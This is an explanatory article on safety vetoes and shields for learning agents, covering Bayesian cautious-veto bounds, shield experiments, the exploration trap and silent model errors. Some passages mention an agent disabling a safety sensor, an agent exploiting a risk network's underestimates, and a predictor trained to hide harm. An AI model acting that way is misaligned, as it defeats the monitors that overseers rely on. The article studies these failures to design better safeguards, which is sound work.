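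Testing δ would require many separate datasets, because δ is the probability that a dataset produces a set that misses the true model. Even if each of the three seeds used a new dataset, a faulty method whose sets missed the true model 20% of the time would have about an even chance of including it all three times.

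## The case for heeding the most cautious plausible theory

Interval shields and their more expressive variants need data on each action in each state. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. A veto can instead keep a list of whole theories about how the world works, weight them by the evidence, and block an action if any theory that is still plausible predicts too much harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) developed this rule and proved bounds for it.

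### From prior to posterior

A theory here is a model that gives a probability to every sequence of observations and a probability of harm to each action. An MDP with one particular set of transition probabilities is a theory, but in other theories what happens next can depend on the whole past.

Each theory has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule turns into a posterior, its probability given the data:

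posterior of a theory = (its prior × the probability of the data under it) / (the sum of the same product over all theories)

Suppose a veto has three theories, each with a prior of 1/3. The data are ten times as probable under A as under B, and nine times as probable under B as under C. The agent proposes an action on which the theories disagree:

| Theory | Posterior | Risk of harm | Posterior × risk |
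|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 0.09 | 20% | 1.8% |
| C | 0.01 | 90% | 0.9% |

The average risk is 3.6%, the sum of the last column. A veto that compares this average with a 5% limit allows the action. But if B is true, the real risk is four times the limit.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the veto averages their risk estimates, the experts who are wrong can outweigh the one who is right. If all the experts are equally credible, only the highest estimate is sure not to understate the risk. When some are less credible, the veto can ignore those whose theories the data have made implausible.

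The expected-harm argument still favours the average if the weights are right, but the weights depend on the prior. If the prior had given C ten times as much weight as A or B, the average would be 10.7%, while the highest estimate among the three theories would still be 90%.

### Which theories count as plausible

The veto ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if:

its posterior ≥ α × (the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it)

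The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. The veto keeps more theories when α is smaller, and its risk estimate is the highest risk under any theory it keeps. In the example, the veto always keeps A, keeps B if α is at most 0.091, and keeps C if α is at most 0.01.

| α | Theories kept | Risk estimate | Decision with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 1% | Allow |
| 0.05 | A and B | 20% | Block |
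| 0.005 | A, B and C | 90% | Block |

With α at 0.2, the estimate is lower than the average, so a large α makes this rule less cautious than averaging. The estimate also jumps from 20% to 90% as α falls past 0.01, and a little new evidence about C can cause the same jump.

The veto evaluates each theory as a whole, so it never combines the worst parts of different theories. For the drone flying between two pillars, using one theory for each of the two wind directions gives the correct risk of 11.8%, while the interval MDP gives 19%.

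When looking several steps ahead, the veto has to compute the risk of the same fallback under every theory, not the risk of the best fallback for each theory. Suppose a car can avoid a hazard by swerving, but there is ice on the left under one theory and on the right under the other. There is a safe swerve under each theory, but the veto cannot determine which theory is correct, and neither swerve is safe under both.

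### The bound for independent data

The first bound applies when observations are independent draws from one distribution, such as a random sample from the logs of a fixed policy. It uses a simpler rule without α. The veto finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and risk, and uses that theory's risk as its estimate. In the example, that theory is B, so the estimate is 20%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some finite number of observations, this estimate is never again lower than the true risk. The true theory must have a positive prior, and no two theories may be identical. The proof has two steps:

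1. With independent data, the true theory eventually gets the highest posterior and keeps it.
2. If the rule then picks another theory, that theory has a lower posterior but at least as large a product, so its risk must be at least as high as the true one.

Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.6 and a risk of 10%, and a rival has the remaining 0.4. The rule picks the rival only if the rival's risk is at least 15%.

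The theorem does not specify how many observations this takes, and before that point the estimate can be far too low. In the example, if C is the true theory, the estimate is 20% but the real risk is 90%. The data an agent gathers while learning are also rarely independent, because what it has seen affects what it does next.

### The bound for dependent data

The second bound does not need independent data and holds from the start. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the α rule never underestimates the risk of any action.

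The guarantee holds because data from the true theory are unlikely to lower its posterior very far. Each observation multiplies this posterior by the probability of the observation under the true theory, divided by the average probability across all theories. The reciprocal of the posterior is multiplied by the inverse of this ratio, which has an expected value of at most 1 if the data come from the true theory. Since the reciprocal therefore does not grow on average, Ville's inequality applies, as it does to the scores in a confidence sequence. It gives the reciprocal at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than this bound, the true theory stays in the set, so the highest risk in the set is at least the true theory's.

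In the example, each theory has a prior of 1/3, so a δ of 5% requires an α below 0.0167. With α at 0.016, the veto drops C and estimates the risk at 20%. Dropping C is justified at the 95% level because, if C were true, its posterior would have at most a 3% chance of ever falling to 1%.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound, which divides the largest product of posterior and risk by δ times the prior of the true theory. In the example, this gives 1.8% / 0.0167, or 108%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

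Unlike a PAC guarantee from counts, the α rule needs no minimum number of samples, but how cautious it must be depends on the prior. The designer does not know which theory is true, so α must be less than δ times the smallest prior of any theory the guarantee should cover. A common kind of prior halves with each extra bit in a theory's description, which gives a 100-bit theory a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With δ = 0.05, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³², and the veto would heed almost any theory that the data had not flatly contradicted.

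### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten slot-machine arms. The agent can see which of ten possible features each arm has. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1.

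If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at the expected average reward of the best arm, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous. An arm whose average is exactly at the threshold explodes half the time. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

There are 1,024 possible hidden vectors. Each is a theory with a prior of 1/1,024, and a program can compute their posteriors exactly. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with each of four vetoes, at several risk limits:

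- One veto cheats by using the risk under the true vector, as a benchmark.
- The second uses the average risk, weighted by the posteriors.
- The third uses the rule for independent data, although the data here are not independent.
- The fourth uses the α rule.

If a veto blocks all ten arms, the episode ends.

Many agents died even under the cheating veto when the limit was 10% per step, because 25 pulls at 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. No agents died under the averaging veto when the limit was low, but with higher limits they died often and generally earned less than those under the cheating veto. The rule for independent data was about as conservative as the α rule with a low α.

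| α | Actions blocked | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Few | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths began to reduce it at the 10% limit |
| Middling | Some | Similar to the averaging veto | Similar to the averaging veto |
| Near 0 | Almost all | Few | Low |

At intermediate values of α, the cautious rule sometimes led to more deaths and less reward than the average, and sometimes the opposite. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule at those values.

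A 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With an α that low, the veto blocks nearly everything, because all 1,024 vectors are equally plausible before the first pull and the veto has to heed the one in which every feature adds to the reward. The explosion threshold is about 4.1, so with a limit of 10%, an arm can pass only if it has at most two of the ten features. In more than half of all episodes no arm passes, and the episode ends before the agent has learned anything.

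A larger α gives up the guarantee, but its estimates might still be high enough in practice. To check this, Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 more episodes in which the agent picked arms at random, with no blocking and no explosions. With a large α, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, so it is a poor reason to trust a large α.

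Cohen and Hutter suggest a better way to relax α, which is to let a trusted mentor act first and then use the resulting posterior as the new prior. If the true theory has reached 50% probability by then, any α below 0.025 gives a 95% guarantee from that point on.

### Pessimistic agents and unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's paper is the forerunner of the cautious veto, though their agent chooses its own actions instead of checking another agent's. The agent adds theories in descending order of posterior probability until their combined probability exceeds β, then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward under those theories. With β at 95%, it would keep A and B in the example. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent lets a mentor choose the action. It also asks the mentor at other times, with a probability that falls towards zero.

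The agent needs no definition of harm. Cohen and Hutter prove that if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The event must be simple enough for the agent's theories to detect. The probability is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

The prior of the true theory is *w*. The constant *c* is the ratio of a doomsday version's prior to *w*, where the doomsday version matches the true theory until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Because both theories predict the same observations before the event, the ratio of their posteriors stays at *c* until then. If β is high enough, the doomsday version stays in the set and the agent avoids the event. With *w* at 10% and *c* at 1%, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 99.995%.

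The same reasoning can protect a veto's own sensors. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one that defines harm as what actually happens and another that defines it as what the sensors record. While the sensors work, no data can distinguish the two. Suppose the second theory has 96% of the posterior and the agent proposes to disable a sensor, which is certain harm under the first theory and harmless under the second. The average risk is 4%, so an averaging veto with a 5% limit allows the action. The α rule with α at 0.01 blocks it. Blocking the first attempt matters because false records would afterward count as evidence for the wrong theory.

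However, for every harmless action that nobody has tried, there is a theory that matches the truth except that it predicts the action will be catastrophic. The system cannot refute that theory unless the veto allows the action. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution as their first open problem, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

### Finding the theories

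Both 2024 bounds assume that the list of theories includes the true one, and this assumption can be false without any visible sign. They also assume that the veto can compute the posteriors, which nobody can do exactly for a rich set of theories. Cohen and Hutter say they gave up tractability to get their guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues hope to train a neural network to approximate the posteriors, so that the slow computation happens before the veto has to act. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the exact posteriors with more computing power alone. Safety could therefore improve as more computing power becomes available.

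Finding the most dangerous plausible theory is harder than estimating an average, and a failed search makes the veto less safe. If the search misses theory C in the example, the average falls only from 3.6% to 2.7%, but the cautious estimate with α at 0.005 falls from 90% to 20%.

The other open problems are also practical. A complete theory of the world may be too large to compute with, so the bounds would have to work with partial explanations. Someone has to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability. And if a neural network estimates the risk, the agent may learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

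### Guaranteed safe AI and LawZero's later design

The 2024 paper is part of a programme called "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple and colleagues set out the same year. They propose AI systems with a world model, a safety specification that defines unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks actions or policies against the specification. In the cautious veto, the weighted theories are the world model, the harm event is the specification, and the comparison with the risk limit is the verifier. The guarantees may be only probabilistic, and Bengio and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can carry out the programme.

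Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Its main project is Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true but pursues no goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes using it to reject another AI's proposed actions if they are likely to cause harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal design for this system, with a different veto rule. The predictor approximates the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over theories. The veto withholds an output if releasing it, compared with releasing nothing, would multiply the odds of harm by at least a set factor. An output that raises the risk from 1% to 3.6%, for example, multiplies the odds by 3.7. This rule is strictest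 when the background risk is low. Going from 0.001% to 0.01% multiplies the odds by ten, while going from 20% to 30% multiplies them by only 1.7.

In this design, an unlikely theory that predicts disaster counts only in proportion to its weight. The 2026 paper relies on conservative thresholds to cover errors in the predictor's estimates. It also notes that many outputs that are each acceptable can together exceed an overall limit, and suggests a risk budget as one remedy.

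The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *R* × *C*

Before training, some share of the possible predictors with similar errors are dangerous. *R* is the largest such share at any level of error, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If each of the 10,000 necessary errors had an independent 1% probability, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A single shared error, such as underestimating the harm of flattery, could cause all 10,000 mistakes.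 They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, but they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

The theorem also measures harm by the exact posterior rather than by real-world outcomes. It therefore does not cover errors that come only from too little data, as LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also acknowledges. The 2024 bound for dependent data covers misleading data, but only if α is small enough to keep the true theory in the set.

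## How much useful behaviour is blocked, and whether caution stops learning

Every cautious rule blocks some actions whose true risk is within the limit. This loss of useful behaviour is small when there is plenty of data, but it can be nearly total when there is little, as in the exploding bandit. The blocking can then also prevent the veto from getting more data.

### How often each veto allows an action

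Suppose the risk limit is 5%, the agent has tried an action a fixed number of times, and, again, any accident happens immediately. A veto that uses the observed accident frequency allows the action if there were at most 5 accidents in 100 tries, or 50 in 1,000. A veto that uses the upper end of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows it only if there were no accidents in 100 tries, or at most 36 in 1,000. The table shows how often each veto would allow the action at different levels of true risk.

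| True risk | Point estimate, 100 tries | Interval, 100 tries | Point estimate, 1,000 tries | Interval, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 98% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 92% | 5% | 100% | 88% |
| 4% | 79% | 2% | 95% | 29% |
| 6% | 44% | 0.2% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 8% | 18% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With 100 tries, neither veto works well. The point-estimate veto allows almost half of the actions with a 6% risk, while the interval veto blocks nearly two thirds of those with only a 1% risk. With 1,000 tries, both vetoes allow actions well inside the limit, and the point-estimate veto makes far fewer dangerous mistakes. They still differ near the limit, where an action with a 4% risk has a 95% chance of passing the point-estimate veto and a 29% chance of passing the interval veto. The interval veto needs about 10,000 tries before it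 almost always allows that action.

These figures are for a single transition. If the 95% confidence has to cover 1,000 transitions at once, the upper end of the interval after 100 tries without an accident is about 10%, so the interval veto allows nothing.

The share of actions blocked is also a poor measure of lost reward, since a block loses little reward if the replacement action is nearly as good. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shields commonly substitute a random safe action or a fixed fallback controller without considering how the choice affects later performance. Their shield simulates safe futures in a model of the environment and uses them to adjust the agent's estimates of each action's value.

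### The exploration trap

In the table, the tries have already happened. If the agent learns while the veto is running, the veto affects which data it gets. An untried action has a very wide interval, so a worst-case veto blocks it. The agent then never takes the action, the interval never narrows, and the veto keeps blocking the action even if it is safe.

Brorholt and colleagues observed this failure in practice. They explain that such a shield does not distinguish between an action known to be risky and one for which there is too little data. Suppose one action has caused 80 accidents in 1,000 tries, which gives an interval of about 6.4% to 9.9%. Another has caused none in ten tries, which gives 0 to 31%. Both upper ends are over the 5% limit, so a worst-case veto, which ignores the lower ends, blocks both actions. The first action's lower end is also over the limit, so that action is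 almost certainly too risky, while the second action's lower end is 0, so it may be harmless.

A veto that wrongly blocks a safe action is therefore slower to be corrected than one that wrongly allows a dangerous action. Allowing a dangerous action leads to accidents, which raise the estimated risk, but blocking a safe one produces no evidence that the estimate is too high.

A veto that uses a point estimate can also block an acceptable action permanently. Suppose the veto checks the observed accident frequency after every try and blocks the action if that frequency is above 5%. A single accident in the first 19 tries is enough to block the action from then on. An action with a true risk of 1% has a 17% chance of being blocked this way.

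A shield can also make learning faster. Jansen and colleagues found that their agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes with a shield, both in Pac-Man and in a task with service robots. In Pac-Man, however, the shield used a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned beforehand, so its probabilities did not depend on the agent's own exploration. The shield mostly prevented quick losses. Caution can stop learning when the agent's actions are the only source of data, so *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026), which tries to reduce overcaution in safety critics, calls for safe learning methods that enforce their constraints without eliminating exploration.

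### A shield that relearns its model

Brorholt and colleagues' 2026 experiments are the most direct test of the trap. Like *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, they alternate between exploring, estimating the model and rebuilding the shield:

1. The program starts with no observations and builds a first shield, under which almost every action looks unsafe if the shield is cautious.
2. At each step, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those the shield permits. With probability 5%, it instead takes a random action from the full list, including blocked ones.
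3. The program records what happened and updates the agent's reward estimates.
4. Every 1,000 episodes, it estimates the transition probabilities again and builds a new shield.

They compared five shields. One used a smoothed point estimate, and the other four used either PAC intervals or linearly updated intervals, each in a robust and an optimistic version. The default was the robust shield with linearly updated intervals, a 5% risk limit and a 100-step horizon.

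A linearly updated interval starts from a guess with a lower end, an upper end and two strengths, which were 5 and 10 in the experiments. The strengths work like numbers of imaginary tries. After *N* tries in which a next state followed *k* times, each end moves towards the observed frequency:

new end = (strength × old end + *k*) / (strength + *N*)

For the lower end of the interval, the program uses the smaller strength if any observed frequency is below its lower bound, and the larger strength otherwise. For the upper end, it uses the smaller strength if any observed frequency is above its upper bound. The smaller strength makes the interval move faster when the data fall outside it.

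If the first guess runs from almost 0 to almost 1, then 2 accidents in 100 tries give an interval of 1.8% to 10.9%, with a higher upper end than the 7.0% from Clopper-Pearson. But the interval has no PAC guarantee, because its width shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, while the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*N*. With 10,000 tries of an action whose true risk is 2%, the interval is only 0.1 percentage points wide, and about a quarter of the time it lies entirely below the true risk.

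The three kinds of estimate also differ in how many accident-free tries a new action needs before the shield allows it. Under a 5% limit, an action with two possible outcomes needs 162 tries with the smoothed point estimate, 190 with the robust linearly updated interval, and about 2,000 with Hoeffding's formula and a 10% failure rate divided among 1,000 transitions. The smoothed estimate is almost as cautious about new actions as the linear interval, so the experiments do not show how a shield based on raw frequencies would have performed.

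### What the shields cost in five environments

The experiments used five small environments, and Brorholt and colleagues repeated each run 100 times:

- In *aircraft* (1,665 states), the agent has to keep its vertical distance from another plane, which changes altitude at random.
- In *antlion* (400 states), an ant walks around a stationary predator to reach a goal, and is more likely to slip towards the predator the closer it gets.
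- In *sinkholes* (400 states), the agent chooses among goals with different rewards and avoids holes along the way.
- In *crossroads* (202 states), the agent chooses between the safe road and the more rewarding one with delayed danger.
- In *gravity* (2,000 states), the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in.

In most environments, the learned shield led to about as many safety violations during training as an "oracle" shield built from the true probabilities. The loss in reward varied much more. In the gravity environment, an agent with no shield earned an average of 30.35 but crashed in 99.2% of episodes. The oracle shield cut the risk to 4.5% and the reward to 19.86. The default learned shield had a similar risk, 3.9%, but earned only 8.27. Slightly less than half of the lost reward therefore came from enforcing safety, and the rest came from having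 to learn the probabilities.

Robust shields were not always safer. In the aircraft environment, the final policy under the default shield had an 8.3% chance of an unsafe episode. Brorholt and colleagues report that optimistic shields, unlike robust ones, let the agent find better routes there. With a robust shield, the agent first found an imperfect route and gathered most of its data on it. These data narrowed the route's intervals, so it looked safer than the alternatives, and later shields forced the agent to stay on it even when a safer route might have existed. The shield relied mostly on its fallback, which permits the actions with the lowest estimated risk when none meets the limit. Because the fallback ranked actions by worst-case risk, it favoured the familiar route over untried ones.

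In the antlion environment, the agent almost never left the area around its starting point when the shield used the smoothed point estimate. It found the goal with both robust interval shields. The heavy smoothing is a likely reason for the difference, though Brorholt and colleagues left the effect of different priors to later work. The robust PAC shield needs more data, so its estimates were sometimes not precise enough.

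Some of these results depend on how often the program rebuilds the shield. The table gives the average reward of the final policy under the default shield, with the chance of an unsafe episode in brackets.

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 (12.9%) | 14.99 (10.5%) | 14.89 (8.3%) | 14.72 (7.0%) |
| Antlion | −10.74 (9.7%) | −10.46 (11.0%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 6.06 (4.0%) |
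| Sinkholes | 78.71 (5.4%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 57.93 (3.6%) |
| Crossroads | 5.12 (0.0%) | 5.12 (0.0%) | 5.12 (0.0%) | 5.12 (0.0%) |
| Gravity | −2.32 (0.0%) | 2.95 (1.9%) | 8.27 (3.9%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

No single interval between shield updates was best. In the antlion environment, updating every 500 episodes instead of every 1,000 turned a positive reward into a large loss and more than doubled the risk. An early update builds the shield from little data, and the agent then gathers more data under that shield, so a mistake may persist. Each update also changes which actions are available, and in three environments the reward dropped at the first update before the agent adapted.

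The horizon mattered even more in the gravity environment. With a six-step horizon, the agent earned a reward of 24.61 and had a 47.1% chance of an unsafe episode, while with 200 steps it earned 1.24 and had a 1.5% chance. In the crossroads, the 100-step horizon that kept the agent off the dangerous road also cut its reward from 9.57 to 5.12. That loss is not overcaution, because the road with the higher reward is dangerous.

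### Optimism and trials outside the shield

The simplest way to keep caution from stopping learning is an optimistic veto, which allows an untried action until the data show that its risk is over the limit. With a 5% limit, blocking an action whose true risk is 20% typically takes about 20 tries and four accidents. If the true risk is 6%, it takes about 2,000 tries and 120 accidents, because the data have to distinguish 6% from 5%. An optimistic veto therefore works best when accidents do little harm, and it exposes whoever is near the agent during learning to that harm.

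A program can also keep both an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) computes both for each quantity it tracks, using the most and least favourable models within a set distance of the best one. A veto with both estimates could at least report when it is blocking an action for lack of data.

To keep the agent learning, Brorholt and colleagues let it ignore the shield on 5% of steps. In a variant they tested where the agent explored only permitted actions, it eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. This made no significant difference in some environments, because the first route was good enough, but in the antlion and gravity environments it kept the agent from finding better routes.

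The remedy weakens the protection, however. In a 100-step episode, an agent that ignores the shield 5% of the time takes about five random actions that the veto cannot block. Even if the final policy is safe, the people around the agent during training may not be. Brorholt and colleagues suggest directing exploration towards the states and actions with the least data. A designer could also exclude actions whose estimated risk is over the limit even at the lower end of its range, since trying them again would cause accidents and do little to change the veto's decision.

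Even a well-directed trial can cause accidents. Under a single 95% Clopper-Pearson check, an action needs 72 tries without an accident to pass a 5% limit. Seventy-two tries will cause about four accidents on average if the action's true risk is 6%, and still have about an even chance of causing at least one if it is 1%.

They also suggest starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter over time, which would concentrate accidents in the early period. That may be acceptable if the operator pays for the damaged equipment. It is harder to justify if the first members of the public to meet the system take the risk and later ones get the benefit.

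### Simulators and human help

In a simulator, the agent can have accidents without hurting anyone, so it can try each action 1,000 or 10,000 times. At those counts, the vetoes in the table mostly agree. Brorholt and colleagues assume that no simulator exists, so their agent has to learn in the real environment. If a simulator exists but understates some danger, the harm falls on the people who encounter the system after training.

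A person could also demonstrate or approve the untried action, as Cohen and Hutter's mentor does. In *The Oversight Game*, Bayati (2025) models a version of this as a game in which the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. Bayati proves that if this is a Markov potential game, where a single shared function tracks how each player gains or loses by changing its behaviour, then acting more independently cannot make the person worse off when it benefits the agent.

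The condition is important because it requires the interests of the agent and the person to be linked in a particular way. Human help also takes the person's time on every request, and may put them at risk when they demonstrate a physical task. A demonstrator who avoids an action because they lack the same information as the veto will not supply the missing data.

### Learning from similar actions

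The agent may be able to learn about a dangerous action by practising a similar but safer one. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) gives the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two 1,000-foot buildings in 1974. A tightrope walker can practise first on a rope a few feet above the ground. The paper's algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration, is an early method that formalises this idea.

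The designer supplies a map that matches each next state after one action with the equivalent next state after another. On the tightropes, "one step further along the practice rope" corresponds to "one step further along the real rope". The designer also supplies a distance Δ for each pair of actions, such that:

the sum, over next states *s′*, of |P(*s′* after the first action) − P(the state equivalent to *s′* after the second action)| ≤ Δ

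If Δ is 0, data from one action apply fully to the other. If Δ is 0.02, the probability of any outcome can differ by at most 1 percentage point, because the others must lose any probability that one outcome gains. Suppose the walker slips 20 times in 1,000 steps on the practice rope. The upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is 3.1%, so the risk of a slip on the real rope is at most 4.1% with the same confidence. A veto with a 5% limit could allow a single step on the real rope without any data from it. If Δ were 0.06, the bound would be 6.1% and the veto would block the step.

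In addition to a risk limit, Roderick and colleagues require an initial set of states and actions that the designer guarantees to be safe. The agent computes an optimistic policy, which assumes that uncertain actions will turn out well, but follows it only if it can establish that the policy will not lead to danger. Otherwise, it investigates the uncertain actions on the way to its goal by practising similar, safe ones.

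They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. They also prove a limit on the number of steps in which the agent does noticeably worse than the best safe policy. The limit grows polynomially with quantities such as the number of states and actions.

The "best safe policy" used for comparison excludes some harmless behaviour because it allows only actions after which the agent can certainly return to the starting set without danger. For example, it excludes entering a place where the agent could stay safely forever but could not return. The method also assumes a finite environment, a known minimum for the nonzero transition probabilities and advance knowledge of which actions are immediately dangerous. Roderick and colleagues tested it in two illustrative environments, where it was either safer or needed fewer samples than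 the existing methods they compared it with.

A program can get much tighter bounds from the same data by using it differently. In later work on shared hidden quantities, Schnitzer and colleagues built four uncertain models of an aircraft system from the same 100,000 simulated runs and used each to bound one probability. In the smallest of three versions of the system, the loosest model gave a range of 61.8% to 82.8% and the tightest gave 72.5% to 76.1%. A veto using the tighter range would block fewer safe actions without any additional trials.

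Among these remedies, learning from similar actions comes closest to escaping the trap without causing accidents, but it relies on the designer's judgement of similarity. A rope a thousand feet up may be exposed to stronger wind than one near the ground. If Δ does not allow for that, practice near the ground will not reveal the mistake, and the walker may be hurt on the high rope.

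## Ways a learned model can be wrong without showing it

Suppose the agent keeps trying the action from the earlier example until it has had 200 accidents in 10,000 tries. The observed frequency is still 2%, but Hoeffding's inequality now gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.4%, down from 15.6% after 100 tries. A worst-case veto with a 5% limit blocked the action before and now allows it. However, all 10,000 tries took place on dry roads, and the true risk on wet roads is 30%.

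After 100 tries, the worst-case veto would have blocked the action in the rain too, but only because its interval was so wide. More data of the same kind narrowed the interval and removed that accidental protection. Requiring higher confidence hardly helps, because lowering δ from 5% to one in a million raises the upper bound to only 4.7%.

In this example, the truth is not among the possibilities the veto covers. This can happen for several reasons, and the approaches do not all fail in the same way.

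### An outcome the model leaves out

Suppose a car that brakes at a bend can stop in its lane, skid onto the verge or skid into oncoming traffic, but the designer left the last outcome off the list of possible transitions. Galesloot and colleagues give every unlisted transition a probability of exactly 0, so even the worst case over the intervals leaves it out. Without such a list, the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson interval for that outcome would still be about 0.04% after 10,000 tries in which it never happened.

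Later data may not correct the mistake. Brorholt and colleagues' formula for the point estimate counts only the listed next states, so it would leave out a head-on collision even if the program had recorded one. If an action has only one listed next state, the formula gives that state a probability of 1 regardless of the data.

Listing extra outcomes is not always safe either. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* requires the lower end of every probability interval to be above zero. Suppose a robot's only way out of a hazardous room is a door that is in fact locked, but the designer lists "the door opens" as a possible result of pushing it. With an unlimited horizon, even a minimum probability of one in 100 million, the value used in Galesloot and colleagues' experiments, makes the worst-case probability of eventually getting out 100%, because the robot can keep pushing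 forever. The veto may therefore let the robot into the room.

### States that the model merges

The wet-road error occurs because the model merges two states that it should keep separate into one, "approaching the bend". Designers often merge states on purpose because a smaller model takes less computation. Könighofer and colleagues recommend dropping features that are irrelevant to safety, which in their drone example may include temperature. Dropping temperature is reasonable unless it is cold enough for ice to form on the rotors.

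Representative data do not solve the problem. If one drive in twenty is on a wet road, the average risk is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.4%. After 10,000 drives Hoeffding's upper bound is 4.8%, so a point-estimate veto and a worst-case veto both allow the action even on wet roads, where the risk is 30%. If half the drives were wet, the average would be 16%, and both vetoes would block the action even on dry roads, where the 2% risk is well within the limit.

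Rain also persists from one bend to the next, which an MDP with merged states cannot represent. On a wet journey with ten such bends, the chance of at least one accident is 97%. The merged model treats each bend as an independent 3.4% risk and predicts 29%.

The soundness theorem for Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield covers merged states, but it assumes that each merged state has one true next-state distribution for each action, and that the learned set contains it. The first assumption fails when one merged state includes both wet and dry roads.

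### A world that has changed

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same. Suppose instead that the road surface wears out after the 10,000 tries and the risk rises permanently to 30%. If the veto keeps adding new drives to the old counts, the observed frequency passes 5% only after about 1,200 more drives, with 360 accidents. A worst-case veto with a Clopper-Pearson interval is only slightly quicker, at about 1,000 drives and 300 accidents. With only the original 100 tries, the observed frequency would have passed 5% after about 12 drives.

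The linearly updated intervals have a partial defence, because they move faster when the data fall outside them and so eventually correct themselves. But an interval's two strengths grow with every try. If they start at 5 and 10, they reach 10,005 and 10,010 after 10,000 tries, and by then data outside the interval move it barely faster than data inside it.

If the world becomes safer, for example because someone has resurfaced a road, the veto tends to block actions that are now safe. The exploration trap can make that error last, because the record contains no evidence of the change.

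Some of the cautious methods can handle change in principle. The adversary in a robust MDP may switch probabilities at any step, so a set that contained both the old and the new risk would cover the change, but intervals built from 10,000 dry drives contain only the old risk. Bengio and colleagues' bound for dependent data also allows the data to shift over time, provided one of the theories describes the shift correctly.

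### A truth outside every theory

Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) notes that a poor prior matters less as data accumulate, but that more data generally cannot fix misspecification. Bengio and colleagues explain that if the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. These theories predict the data best on average, but they are not necessarily the best at predicting danger.

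Suppose again that one drive in twenty is wet, so the average accident rate is 3.4%. The veto starts with equal priors on two theories, one that the rate is 2% everywhere and one that it is 10% everywhere. Both are false, but the first fits the average better. A 95% guarantee requires an α just below 0.025, and after about 130 typical drives the posterior of the 10% theory falls below α. The veto then drops the only theory that would make it block the action in the rain.

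The proof behind the α rule protects only the true theory from being dropped, not a false one, however useful its caution might be.

One remedy is to raise each theory's likelihood to a power below 1, called the learning rate, so that the data count for less. With a learning rate of 0.4, the veto would keep the 10% theory for about 330 drives instead of 130, which delays the error but doesn't prevent it.

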